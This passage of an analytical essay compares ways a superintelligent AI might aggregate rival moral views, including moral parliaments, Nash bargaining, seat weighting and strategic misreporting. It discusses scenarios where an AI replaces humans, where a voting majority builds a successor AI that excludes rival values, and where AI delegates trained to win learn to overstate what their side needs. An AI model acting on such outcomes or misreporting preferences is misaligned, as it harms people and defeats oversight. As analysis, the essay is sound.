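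In the opening example, a surrogate goal could prevent the universe from being filled with suffering if the talks failed. But the hedonists' delegate would respond to the harmless threat exactly as it would have to the real one, so a successful threat would still leave the hedonists with 5 per cent.

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which are agreements that make all sides at least as well off however they would otherwise have behaved. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate the idea with a version of Chicken, a game in which each player can dare or swerve and disaster follows if both dare. The players agree in advance to change the payoffs:

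| What the players do | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| The first dares and the second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Two players in a game of Chicken can change their payoffs with side payments and, if both dare, a lottery that sometimes treats them as if both had swerved. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players face the same strategic choices and should behave as before. They don't have to agree on who would have swerved, which helps when value systems can't agree on a disagreement point, because each side can accept the change while still expecting to win.

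But the guarantee is limited. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies players who act through computer programs that can renegotiate a bad outcome. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, renegotiation can guarantee each player the lowest payoff they would get from any efficient outcome, but no more. For two linear views dividing the universe, that minimum is zero for both, because giving everything to one side is efficient. A guarantee of zero rules out a universe of suffering, which the hedonists rate at −1, but still allows a 95–5 split. If the plural view needs only a hundredth of the universe, every efficient division gives the hedonists at least 99 per cent, so they are guaranteed that much, while the plural view is still guaranteed nothing.

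## The moral parliament: delegates who negotiate and vote

A moral parliament replaces the Nash product with a negotiation followed by a vote. In the running example, the delegates agree on a mixed universe if some mixture nearly satisfies both sides. But if both views are linear, the voting rule that Newberry and Ord prefer can give everything to the larger party.

### From seats to a decision

The procedure starts with seats. These are proportional to credence, so in a parliament of a hundred, one delegate stands for one percentage point. Credences with fractions of a point just need a bigger parliament. (Handing out seats is harder when the parties are people.)

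Newberry and Ord leave it to common sense to decide what the parliament votes on. They would convene it for decisions with real moral stakes and reasonably clear options, and they don't try to put every conceivable option on the agenda. Delegates have more to trade when the agenda contains several motions.

Before voting, the delegates negotiate. They can trade votes on different motions, propose new options or agree to back a compromise. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives an example from ordinary politics. A group that wants more immigration and cares little about taxes can trade votes with a group that wants low taxes and cares little about immigration.

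Finally, each delegate casts one vote on each motion. The delegates believe that the parliament uses proportional chances voting, in which an option with 30 per cent of the votes has a 30 per cent chance of winning. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. Bostrom called this deception "an extra trick" in his 2009 post.

If every delegate voted for their favourite option, the lottery they expect would be the random dictator point. Newberry and Ord avoid the word "dictator" because the delegates bargain before voting, so the ballot drawn at random may name a compromise that several parties agreed on.

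The design has gaps. Bostrom wanted to stop delegates from blackmailing one another, but he had not fully specified the ban and had no rule for setting the agenda. He said so in a comment reprinted in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 LessWrong thread where contributors tried to formalize the idea. Newberry and Ord add a preferred voting rule but no theory of how delegates would negotiate. They admit that specifying the best possible parliament may be about as hard as specifying the ideal form of government.

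### Why the delegates expect a lottery

In an ordinary majority vote, a party with 60 of the 100 seats has no reason to listen to the other 40 delegates. If it expects a lottery, it faces a 40 per cent chance of losing. Even a party with five seats poses a 5 per cent risk, so the majority party has reason to ask what those five delegates would accept instead. Expecting a lottery therefore protects minorities and rewards anyone who finds an option that most delegates like.

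A real lottery would sometimes pick an option that almost everyone opposes. Counting the votes at the end prevents that. Newberry and Ord concede that members of a real parliament would eventually notice the deception, but they think it is fine to stipulate that imaginary delegates don't. (An AI that simulated intelligent delegates might find it harder to keep them in the dark.)

The lottery can also give a tiny party enormous leverage. Suppose that 99 delegates hold the plural view and one wants to fill the universe with suffering, which the others rate at −100. If everyone votes for their favourite, the 99 expect

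0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

The other delegates would rather let utilitronium have the whole universe, which they rate at 0. The lone delegate could get almost any concession by agreeing to vote differently, even though its vote would have made no difference to the final count. Newberry and Ord argue that the parliament avoids fanaticism because a theory can't gain influence by treating more situations as high-stakes. That may be right, but the lone delegate's leverage here comes from how much the other delegates have to lose.

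### Kira's dinner

Newberry and Ord illustrate the parliament with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Her own welfare would be highest with the pie, then the linguine, then the curry. She divides her credence between four views:

| Delegates | View | Permissible options |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Human Welfare: only human welfare matters | Pork pie |
| 30 | Vertebrate Welfare: pigs matter, clams hardly at all | Linguine |
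| 10 | Animal Welfare: humans, pigs and clams all matter | Curry |
| 20 | No Pork: eating pork is always wrong | Linguine or curry |

Kira would choose the pie if she followed the theory she finds most likely. If she instead chose the option most likely to be permissible, she would pick the linguine, which has a 50 per cent chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think MEC would probably favour the curry, because much more is at stake under the views that give moral weight to animals or forbid pork.

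They expect the parliament to choose the curry too, though they say the example has too little structure for a formal verdict. Sixty delegates want to argue against the pie, the Animal Welfare delegates want to argue against the linguine, and nobody strongly objects to the curry.

This prediction is doubtful if dinner is the only motion. The Human Welfare delegates rank the curry last, so they would prefer any lottery among the three dishes to a guaranteed curry. Suppose they rate the pie at 1, the linguine at 0.8 and the curry at 0. If the No Pork delegates side with the curry, the vote splits 40–30–30 between pie, linguine and curry, and the Human Welfare delegates' expected value is 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.64. They could then offer to drop the pie if the No Pork delegates back the linguine. The linguine would get 90 votes, raising the Human Welfare delegates' expected value to 0.72. The Vertebrate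 Welfare delegates would welcome the deal, and the No Pork delegates would no longer risk pork being served. Only the ten Animal Welfare delegates would have reason to complain, and they couldn't stop the deal.

The curry can win the Human Welfare delegates' votes only if other delegates offer them something outside this motion, such as support in the vote on Kira's next holiday. Newberry and Ord allow such trades when several decisions come before the parliament together. The Human Welfare delegates may not care much about dinner, but they can act on that only if they can trade their votes for something they care about more.

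And if the talks fail, the final count at 40–30–30 gives Kira the pork pie, which 60 delegates consider wrong.

A contributor to the *Polymath-style attack* thread describes a simpler case with the same difficulty, in which the parliament makes a single choice between A and B. A is vastly worse than B according to one theory, but a tiny bit better according to a slightly more probable one. If the delegates have no other motions to trade votes on, A wins. The contributor thinks the parliament should take account of how strongly the delegates feel. Someone else suggests that the delegates negotiate before they know which decisions will come up. That could help a person who makes thousands of choices, but it is less clear what it would mean for an AI that divides the universe once.

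### Putting utilitronium to the vote

Suppose an AI consults a parliament with 40 hedonist and 60 plural delegates. If both parties vote for their favourite outcome, the delegates expect a 40 per cent chance of a universe full of utilitronium and a 60 per cent chance of one full of human flourishing. Someone proposes a mixture that the hedonists rate at 0.99 and the plural delegates at 0.95.

| Option | Value to hedonist delegates | Value to plural delegates |
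|---|---|---|
| Lottery between the two favourites | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| The mixture | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Both parties prefer the mixture, so it can pass with all 100 votes. It might be 99 per cent utilitronium and 1 per cent for human flourishing, if that 1 per cent gives the plural view's delegates most of what they want.

However, the plural delegates could hold out for more. The hedonists would accept any share above 40 per cent, and the parliament's rules don't determine where between 40 and 99 per cent the two parties will settle. Nash bargaining could determine this, using the lottery as the disagreement point. If the last 5 per cent of the plural view's value rises evenly with its share, the result is 99 per cent utilitronium.

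If both views are linear, there is no such room for agreement. To do better than the lottery, the hedonists would need more than 40 per cent of the universe and the plural delegates more than 60 per cent, which is impossible. An exact 40–60 split is as good as the lottery for both parties, so they might agree to it, but neither gains by giving up its first choice. If both vote for their first choices, the plural delegates cast 60 votes for human flourishing, the hedonists cast 40 for utilitronium, and the plural view gets everything.

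With 51 hedonist delegates, the whole universe would become utilitronium. The weighted sum gives the same all-or-nothing results when a = b = 1. The parliament's one advantage is that raising a to 120 makes no difference, because utilitronium needs the most votes to win, however efficiently it produces pleasure.

A small departure from linearity in one view could raise utilitronium's share of the universe from nothing to two-fifths. Suppose that the plural delegates are slightly averse to risk, so they value a share x at x^0.9. They would then prefer any guaranteed share above 57 per cent to a 60 per cent chance of everything. The hedonists still want more than 40 per cent, so both parties gain from a deal that gives utilitronium between 40 and 43 per cent.

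A small loss from dividing the universe has the opposite effect. If division wastes even one per cent of the resources, every split is worse than the lottery for at least one of two linear parties. Under Nash bargaining, the hedonists would at least get their 40 per cent chance. In the parliament, they would refuse 39 per cent of the universe because they believe they have that chance, and would then lose the vote and get nothing.

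Newberry and Ord present compromise as the parliament's main advantage over MEC. They argue that some versions could choose a compromise whose weighted sum is lower than that of either extreme. If two theories have equal numbers of delegates, and each extreme is worth 1 to one theory and 0 to the other, a parliament might choose a compromise worth 0.45 to both. But for delegates who expect a lottery between the extremes, that lottery has an expected value of 0.5, so they would reject the compromise unless they dislike risk or these numbers don't reflect their attitudes to gambles.

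### Shares of seats and shares of resources

A view with 10 per cent of the delegates doesn't necessarily get 10 per cent of the resources. In an online discussion of partly utilitarian AI, one person imagined an AI guided by a parliament in which utilitarians hold more than a tenth of the seats, and expected it to achieve a decent fraction of what a fully utilitarian AI would. Another replied that in Bostrom's proposal, the AI acts as if it were certain of whatever policy wins the vote, so it doesn't set aside a tenth of the resources for a tenth of the delegates. The first person accepted this reading of the original proposal, but had been thinking of a parliament that represents different people's values rather than one agent's uncertainty.

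For linear views, the reply is correct. But the vote doesn't always leave a small party with nothing, as a parliament of 10 hedonist and 90 plural delegates shows:

| How the plural delegates value resources | What the delegates do | Utilitronium's share |
|---|---|---|
| Linearly | Vote for their favourites | 0% |
| Linearly | Settle their indifference with a split | 10% |
| A hundredth is worth 0.95 to them | Agree on a mixture | Anywhere from just over 10% to about 99% |

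The optimist in the exchange expected most rivals of utilitarianism to care little about scale, so a small fraction of the universe would easily satisfy them. The sceptic answered that if two parties have equal power, the one that is easy to satisfy may still demand half of the resources. Both outcomes are possible within the last row, because the plural delegates would accept a hundredth rather than run a 10 per cent risk of losing everything, but they needn't offer the hedonists much more than a tenth.

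Anyone who wants resources divided in proportion to seats therefore has to write that into the rules. A parliament that decides by a final vote has no such rule, but the marketplace that Kaczmarek and colleagues propose gives each theory its share at the outset.

### When the count spoils the deal

The delegates plan for a lottery that never takes place, and this can leave a theory worse off than if its delegates had refused to compromise. A contributor to the *Polymath-style attack* thread considers two theories that rank three options in opposite orders. The theory that favours B gets 90 per cent of its maximum from the middle option, C, while the theory that favours A gets only 40 per cent. A lottery with a two-thirds chance of C and a one-third chance of A gives each theory 60 per cent of its maximum, compared with 50 per cent from a coin toss between A and B.

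Suppose that each theory has 50 delegates and they carry out this deal by casting 67 votes for C and 33 for A. C then wins, which gives the theory that ranks A highest 40 per cent of its maximum, less than its expected 50 per cent without a deal.

The delegates could avoid the problem by putting the whole lottery on the agenda as a single option. All 100 could vote for it, and it would win. But the parliament would then have to hold a real lottery, which the final count was supposed to make unnecessary.

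### Majorities that go in circles

Newberry and Ord concede that their parliament can contradict itself from one vote to the next. They use a standard example from voting theory, the Condorcet paradox, with three theories that each have a third of the delegates:

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Worst | Second |
| B | Second | Best | Worst |
| C | Worst | Second | Best |

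Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. An AI that compared plans for the universe two at a time could start with A, switch to C, then to B and then back to A, using up resources at each step without any delegate changing their mind.

Negotiation doesn't help when each vote is separate and covers only two options, because the majority has no reason to give way. Considering A, B and C together would stop the AI from going in circles, but it would produce a three-way tie. Newberry and Ord say that the inconsistency would disappear if the parliament settled everything in one enormous decision, which would be too complicated to give practical guidance.

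They consider this a major theoretical defect, but a nearly unavoidable one for any method that escapes fanaticism. They cite a 2013 result by the philosopher Nick Beckstead that, under uncertainty about facts, every approach either takes reckless gambles for huge stakes, is excessively timid about them, or ranks options inconsistently across choices. The weighted sum is consistent but risks recklessness, and the parliament gives up consistency to avoid that risk. For a single choice about the whole universe, inconsistency between choices seems the smaller worry.

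### A parliament inside an AI

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, discusses the parliament as a goal for an AI. He argues that competition between companies and between armies will favour selfish AI systems. He also worries that an AI with only one moral theory would take it to an extreme. A utilitarian AI might decide that humans use resources inefficiently and replace them with digital life. A Kantian AI, which follows strict moral rules, might leave humans alive without trying to improve their lives.

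He therefore suggests that an AI simulate a parliament of stakeholders and act on its decisions. In his example, utilitarians have 40 per cent of the delegates, Kantians 30 per cent, and virtue ethicists, who judge actions by the character they express, 30 per cent. The utilitarians might want to replace humans, which the Kantians would adamantly oppose. The two groups could agree to have the AI keep humans alive and make their lives go as well as possible. Hendrycks thinks people would be much better off under this deal than if either group were in charge alone.

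Whether the utilitarians would sign depends on what the deal covers. With 40 per cent of the delegates, they expect 40 per cent of their maximum from the lottery. A deal that protects people on Earth and leaves the other galaxies to digital minds would give them well over that. If the deal reserved the whole universe for humans, and digital minds did get 120 times as much out of the same resources, the utilitarians would receive less than one per cent of their maximum and refuse.

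The consequences of a refusal depend on how the parliament counts votes, which Hendrycks doesn't specify. Under Newberry and Ord's rule, his numbers could lead the AI to replace everyone. If the Kantians and virtue ethicists want slightly different futures for humanity and each group votes for its own, replacement wins 40–30–30. The delegates who oppose it hold 60 per cent of the seats, but they see no need to unite because they believe a lottery will decide the outcome, and uniting wouldn't reduce the 40 per cent chance of replacement that they think they face. Suppose each group considers the other's future 95 per cent as good as its own. If both supported the same future, the group that preferred it would expect to gain slightly and the other would expect to lose by the same amount.

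The *Polymath-style attack* thread suggests several remedies for split votes. The parliament could vote yes or no on one bill at a time, or use approval voting, in which delegates support as many options as they like. It could also eliminate options one by one, with delegates who forget after each round that they have voted before. A last round between replacing humans and either human future would then go 60–40 in favour of humans. But voting on pairs of options makes cycles possible again.

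Hendrycks expects a parliament to make catastrophe less likely, though he doesn't claim it would guarantee good results. He recommends combining it with other safeguards.

A safeguard would have to address the danger that a majority abolishes the parliament. A contributor to the thread reports that participants in two Boston workshops considered an AI that gets its values from a voting system and is about to build a more powerful successor. Someone proposes a successor that represents only some of the existing value systems. The proposal gets the votes of all the included systems, so it passes if they have enough votes. The participants tried several voting systems and found none that reliably prevented this. They thought a special rule for building successors might work but would be hard to write without loopholes.

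In the running example, the 60 plural delegates could vote for a successor with no hedonists in it. Another contributor thinks the delegates' expectation of a lottery might help, since each party would fear a successor that excluded it and might agree to ban such proposals in advance. Both parties have good reason to accept the ban when they can get the mixture worth 0.99 and 0.95 to them. Two linear parties don't, because they value a lottery over who controls the successor exactly as much as a permanent 40–60 split. And some delegates might refuse the ban if they expected a chance to exclude their opponents first.

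## Who gets a delegate and how much weight it carries

Before value systems can bargain or vote, someone has to decide which of them count as separate parties and how much weight each gets. These decisions can move utilitronium's share of the universe from almost nothing to almost everything, even if nobody's values change.

### When one theory becomes ten

The simplest way to handle moral uncertainty is to follow the theory one finds most credible, a rule known as "my favourite theory". Newberry and Ord describe someone with 90 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 10 per cent in egoism. If this person finds ten varieties of utilitarianism equally plausible, each gets 9 per cent and egoism becomes the favourite. The rule may then require an act that the person is 90 per cent sure is wrong. Philosophers call this the problem of theory individuation, because what the rule recommends depends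 on what counts as a single theory.

An AI that followed its favourite theory would have the same problem. With 60 per cent credence in the hedonist view, it would turn everything into utilitronium. If its designers distinguished two kinds of hedonism and gave each 30 per cent, it would follow the plural view, which has 40 per cent, and make no utilitronium.

Gustafsson and Torpman (2014), in *In defence of my favourite theory*, recommend the rule because it gives consistent choices over time and needs no common scale. They treat two theories as one if the person is certain never to face a choice on which the theories disagree. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, object that this test leaves almost every theory with a tiny share of the person's credence. In their example, Tracy is 98 per cent sure of prioritarianism, which gives extra importance to benefits for people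 who are worse off. She doesn't know how much extra, so she divides her credence among 98 versions that disagree only in very rare cases. Each version gets 1 per cent, so under the rule she follows utilitarianism, which has the other 2 per cent.

Gustafsson, who had defended the rule, argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that it can also recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory the person takes seriously. He finds the same fault in several other methods that avoid a common scale.

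The weighted sum doesn't have the individuation problem, since ten copies of a theory at 9 per cent each add as much to the total as one copy at 90. The moral parliament also avoids it, at least for exact copies, because delegates vote as individuals, so ninety utilitarian delegates cast the same votes whether they sit as one party or ten.

### Exact copies under Nash bargaining

Nash's original rule has no exponents, so every party counts equally. Let h be the share of the universe that becomes utilitronium. If the hedonist view and the plural view have one delegate each, that share is half. If the hedonist view has three delegates and the plural view has one, the rule maximises h × h × h × (1 − h), and the share rises to three-quarters. With n hedonist delegates against one, it is n/(n + 1). Anyone who wants more utilitronium therefore has a reason to describe hedonism in more ways, so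 that each description gets its own delegate.

The unweighted rule also gives people a smaller share if they bargain as a group. Tomasik points out that egoists are separate parties even though they accept the same theory, because each has a separate goal. He suggests that they might form collective-bargaining units to make trading easier. Under the unweighted rule, ten linear egoists facing one hedonist would get ten-elevenths of the universe between them if they bargained separately, but only half if they bargained as a unit.

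Weights remove both effects, because the exponents of identical copies add up to the original exponent. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this property clone independence, and consider its absence a key problem for "my favourite theory".

Giving parties weights that add up to the right total isn't always enough, though. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), Ecoffet and Lehman consider a system in which each theory has a budget equal to its credence and gets votes equal to the square root of the budget it uses. In a trolley problem, utilitarianism has 60 per cent credence and casts √0.6 ≈ 0.77 votes for switching the trolley to another track. Deontology, which judges acts by moral rules, has 40 per cent and casts √0.4 ≈ 0.63 votes for doing nothing. Switching wins with 55 per cent of the vote.

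If the designer splits deontology into two variants with 20 per cent each, the variants together buy 2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.89 votes, and doing nothing wins with 54 per cent. Both variants recommend what the original theory did, but they get more votes between them because each additional vote a theory buys uses more of its budget than the last. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid the problem by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence.

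### Near-copies

Clone independence covers only copies with identical preferences. Suppose ten hedonist views each have 4 per cent of the weight and the plural view has the other 60 per cent. Each hedonist view favours a different kind of utilitronium and values the other nine kinds at a fraction s of the value it gives its own.

If utilitronium gets a share h, divided equally among the ten kinds, each hedonist view has a utility of

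h·(1 + 9s)/10.

The factor (1 + 9s)/10 is the same for every h, so it has no effect on the Nash solution. Utilitronium still gets 40 per cent of the universe, just as it would if there were one hedonist view with all 40 per cent of the weight. But the hedonists get much less of what they want:

| Value of a rival kind of utilitronium (s) | What each hedonist view gets, as a share of its maximum |
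|---|---|
| 1 (exact copies) | 40% |
| 0.9 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 8% |
| 0 | 4% |

The essay *No easy eutopia* defines one future as more than twice as good as another if a coin toss between the first and near-term extinction is better than the second for certain. This suggests a way to estimate s, which is below 0.5 for a hedonist who would rather toss a coin between their own utilitronium and extinction than accept a universe of a rival kind. The essay also describes a view on which only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value. If that is true of pleasure, s may be low for most pairs of hedonists.

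Near-copies also change the amount of utilitronium under other rules. Suppose the ten hedonist views have 6 per cent each and the plural view has 40, with a = b = 1. A single hedonist view with 60 per cent would get the whole universe under the weighted sum, but ten separate views get it only if 0.06·(1 + 9s) exceeds 0.4, which requires s above 0.63.

The parliament is even more sensitive to how theories are split. Ten hedonist parties with six seats each could win by backing a mixture of all ten kinds. But each party values a 60 per cent chance of the mixture as much as the lottery it expects if everyone votes for their favourite. They therefore have no reason to unite, and may lose the final count with six votes each to a rival with 40, even if s is 0.99. Newberry and Ord's claim that splitting a theory is harmless doesn't apply here, because it covers only variants that agree about the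 choice at hand.

Divisions on the plural side have the opposite effect. Six plural parties with ten seats each could lose everything to one hedonist party with 40. People who value human flourishing probably disagree about more things than hedonists do, since their ideals include different religions, cultures and ways of life. They may also be happier with each other's second choices.

### Credence, head count or power

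Suppose an AI's designers have 30 per cent credence in the hedonist view, 2 per cent of living people hold it, and its supporters would have a 10 per cent chance of winning a struggle for control. If the hedonist view and its rival both value resources linearly and get nothing without a deal, Nash bargaining gives utilitronium 30, 2 or 10 per cent of the universe, depending on which number sets the hedonist view's weight.

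Weighting delegates by credence requires deciding whose credence to use. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord leave open whether it should be the credence a person actually has or the credence they ought to have. The two could differ greatly if a superintelligent AI found arguments that ought to make everyone 95 per cent sure of hedonism. The plural view could then be left with 5 per cent of the universe before any human had heard those arguments.

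Most people don't hold one complete moral theory, which complicates weighting theories by head count, even though that seems more democratic. Suppose everyone on Earth has 10 per cent credence in hedonism and 90 per cent in the plural view. A census of each person's favourite theory would record no hedonists and give utilitronium no weight, while a census that added up credences would give it a weight of 10 per cent. The first census applies "my favourite theory" to each person separately, so it leaves out everyone's doubts.

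Weighting delegates by head count also protects people only to the extent that they want a lot. Suppose 98 per cent of eight billion people would each be fully satisfied with one galaxy, and the other 2 per cent are linear hedonists. The satiable majority would use about 8 per cent of Bostrom's hundred billion galaxies, and the rest would become utilitronium.

Tomasik thinks the real choice is much narrower, because compromises are "necessarily weighted by power" even though people feel that everyone deserves an equal say. He discusses picturing value systems as arrows, whose length can stand for either the number of adherents or their power. The arithmetic is the same either way, but we would count adherents to judge which deal is fair and measure power to help predict which deal would last.

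However, power can affect the bargain through the disagreement point without also setting the weights. In the earlier example of a war that destroys part of the universe, power determined how to divide what would survive, and the weights determined how to divide what peace would save. If power also sets the weights, head count has no influence, and the hedonists' share equals their chance of winning, no matter how destructive the war would be. Tomasik's argument shows that each group must get at least what it expects from fighting, but not that the powerful must also get most of the surplus.

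### Weight that depends on the situation

A value system might also deserve more weight in some situations than in others. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) initially weight each moral theory by the share of people who endorse it, then adjust that weight to the circumstances. They would give less weight to theories that judge acts by their consequences when an AI has little computing power or the consequences are very uncertain. Rule-based theories would lose weight in novel situations, which the rule-makers may not have foreseen.

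It is hard to predict which way this would push a superintelligent AI. Suppose the hedonist view starts with a weight of 0.4 and the plural view with 0.6. If the hedonist weight is multiplied by 0.1, because nobody can foresee the effects of rebuilding galaxies, and the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, the hedonist view gets 6 per cent. If only the plural view's weight is cut by that factor, because it rests on rules made for life on Earth, the hedonist view gets 87 per cent. An AI with enormous computing power could foresee the effects better, but the situation would still be entirely new.

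Szabo and Modgil go further and let the weights differ between the options in a single choice. Their example is a firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. It can save scarce insulin in the left-hand room or an unconscious patient in the right-hand room. Act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, starts with a weight of 0.6. Two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where it has them and otherwise calculates consequences, starts with 0.4. Both theories rate the insulin higher:

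| | Insulin: adjusted weight | Insulin: value | Patient: adjusted weight | Patient: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The robot is bad at calculating consequences, so each theory's weight falls by a factor of ten wherever its verdict depends on calculation. For the insulin, both theories have to calculate, so their relative weights stay the same. For the patient, two-level utilitarianism can apply a simple rule to save lives, so it has nearly all the weight after rescaling. MEC therefore chooses the patient, although both theories prefer the insulin.

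This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires a procedure to prefer one option to another if every theory does. Szabo and Modgil prove that MEC can violate it under both of the adjustment methods they study. They compare the result with Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. For example, UC Berkeley admitted men at a higher rate overall, although women did about as well or better in most departments. Women applied more often to departments that were hard to get into.

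Szabo and Modgil don't think the violation is a problem, because it reflects differences in how reliable the theories' verdicts are. But a two-level utilitarian who knew that the calculation was unreliable might no longer rate the insulin above the patient. It seems better to correct the estimate than to change the theory's authority from one option to the next. If an AI used weights that varied this way to plan a universe, it could choose a plan that both hedonists and their opponents consider worse than another available plan.

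Weights that vary between options would also make the result of Nash bargaining depend on utility scale, because changing the scale would no longer multiply every option's score by the same factor. The choice of scale could then affect how much utilitronium there is. Adjusting the weights once, for the whole decision, avoids both problems.

### Animals, future people and digital minds

Pigs and clams have no delegates of their own in the parliament that decides Kira's dinner. The pigs' welfare depends on 40 delegates from the two views that value it, and the clams' on ten. If weights come from head count or power, animals likewise depend on how many people care about them and how powerful those people are. Tomasik notes that someone who values every organism equally may still have to accept a deal that reflects human power, though he expects concern for animals to grow dramatically in the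 coming decades.

Indirect representation can still protect animals. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe Susan, who is equally unsure whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters and has three options. The first is permissible if their welfare doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does. The second is the reverse, and the third is slightly wrong either way. MEC would favour the third option, and so would Nash bargaining if the disagreement point were the worst result for each theory, but "my favourite theory" would never choose it.

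If animals get seats of their own, someone has to decide what their delegates should want. A delegate for a particular hen might ask for space, food and safety, which would take almost none of the universe's resources. A delegate who treated the hen's pleasure as something worth producing anywhere would vote with the hedonists. If seats were assigned by head count, insects alone would far outnumber people, so delegates of the second kind could have nearly everything turned into utilitronium.

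Future people and digital minds raise a harder problem, because which of them will exist depends on the decision. Suppose the resources that support one human life could support 120 digital minds, as in the earlier example, and that each mind favours the use of resources that supports it. The weights now depend on who counts:

| Who counts | Hedonist weight | Utilitronium under Nash bargaining |
|---|---|---|
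| Living people, 2 per cent of them hedonists | 0.02 | 2% |
| Everyone who could exist under either view's favourite outcome | 120/121 | 99% |
| Everyone who would exist in the chosen outcome | Depends on the outcome | 0% or 100% |

Giving a delegate to everyone who could exist brings back the advantage that Nash bargaining was supposed to remove. Under that rule, the claim that utilitronium is 120 times as valuable doesn't affect the outcome, but 120 times as many delegates would.

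Counting only those who would exist in the chosen outcome is circular, because the outcome determines who is counted. A universe with no utilitronium has no digital minds to ask for any. If one per cent of the universe is utilitronium, its minds make up 55 per cent of the population. Dividing resources in proportion to population then raises their share of the population to 99 per cent, and repeating the division raises it further. The only stable outcomes are therefore a universe with no utilitronium and one with nothing else.

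These figures assume that the minds in utilitronium want something. The minds in Bostrom's version might have no memory or language, and perhaps no preferences about the universe. Such minds would need no delegates if delegates represent preferences, but a great many if delegates represent welfare.

One could deny possible beings delegates altogether, on the view that an outcome can be better or worse only for people who exist anyway. The forum post *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* gives an argument against such views. If personal identity has no deep reality, changing the course of someone's life creates new "person-moments", which is no different in principle from creating a new person. The post allows that there may be some way to rescue these views. But even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the welfare of possible beings matters, not that they should help choose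 the outcome that creates them. Living people who care about possible beings, including total utilitarians, can use their own weight to represent them.

Digital minds that already exist when the bargaining starts have a stronger claim to seats, but a group could make millions of copies of its supporters to gain votes. Clone independence suggests making the copies share their creator's weight. A hedonist who made a billion copies would then gain no influence, but each copy would have a billionth of a vote through no fault of its own.

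## When delegates misstate what they want

Nash bargaining and the moral parliament both require delegates to report what each value system wants, and delegates can often get more by misreporting it. With equal weights, the logarithmic plural view gets about 8 per cent of the universe if its delegates describe it truthfully, and 50 per cent if they claim it is linear.

Delegates can misstate what they want even if a single AI runs the whole procedure. The delegates might be living people, AI agents that people send to bargain for them, or models trained to argue for a value system. Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, for example, propose an automated parliament in which AI models represent deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. If training rewards a model for winning good terms for its side, the model may learn to overstate what its side needs, even if nobody intended it to.

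### The reward for seeming insatiable

Nash bargaining gives fewer resources to a view whose value levels off quickly, so that view's delegates gain by hiding this. In the table, the hedonist view is linear and its delegates say so. The plural view is logarithmic, and its delegates either admit this or claim that it is linear too.

| Plural view's weight | Its share: honest, then lying | Its true value, as a share of its maximum | Hedonist view's value, as a share of its maximum |
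|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 41%, then 90% | 94%, then 99% | 59%, then 10% |
| 0.5 | 8%, then 50% | 82%, then 95% | 92%, then 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.2%, then 10% | 68%, then 83% | 99%, then 90% |

A delegate for a satiable plural view that needs only a hundredth of the universe gains nothing from the same lie, because honesty already gets the view everything it needs. The delegate also loses nothing by lying, and with equal weights the lie would take almost half of the universe from the hedonists. People who dislike utilitronium may welcome that, but both views can be nearly satisfied only if the delegate admits how little the satiable view needs.

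*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) reports a result from Crawford and Varian's *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (1979): each party does best to claim that the value it gets from more of a good levels off as little as possible, whatever the other party claims. If the rules let parties claim only linear value or diminishing returns, both claim linear value and split a single good equally.

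*Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez 2003) gives an example equivalent to a linear hedonist view facing a plural view whose value is the square root of its share. The plural view gets a third if everyone is honest, and half if its delegates claim that its value is linear too. The hedonists can't gain by lying, because their value is already as linear as the rules allow.

Gómez then lets the parties claim increasing returns as well. In his model, a coin toss decides who gets everything if the parties' claims make the set of possible deals non-convex. Any division that both parties actually prefer to the coin toss is then stable, meaning that neither would gain by changing its claim alone. The logarithmic plural view could get anything from about a thousandth of the universe to half of it.

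The party that commits itself first has an advantage. Hedonists could insist that 99.9 per cent of the universe is worth only half as much to them as all of it. The plural view's delegates could then make a compatible claim and accept the remaining thousandth, or face a coin toss that they value about as much. The hedonists' claim works much like a threat, although they haven't said they will harm anyone.

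### Lies that waste value

When there is only one resource, a lie moves it from one side to the other without wasting any. With several resources, delegates can also lie about which ones they prefer, and no single lie is best against every opponent. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) showed that lying can still lead to the same result as a market in which both parties have equal incomes and buy what they really want. In the earlier example of stars and planets, one such market gives the hedonist view all the stars and the plural view all the planets, as honest reports would. But other results are possible, and Kıbrıs warns that manipulation can leave everyone worse off than some alternative would.

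Suppose both views are linear and have equal weight, and a hybrid good is worth 0.7 to each. Honest delegates devote the whole universe to the hybrid. If the plural view's delegates claim that it is worth only 0.4 to them, Nash bargaining compensates them by giving a sixth of the universe to pure human flourishing. If both sides make this claim, the hybrid seems worse than an even split, so the bargain includes none of it.

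| Who understates the hybrid | Hedonist view's true value | Plural view's true value |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70% | 70% |
| The plural view's delegates | 58% | 75% |
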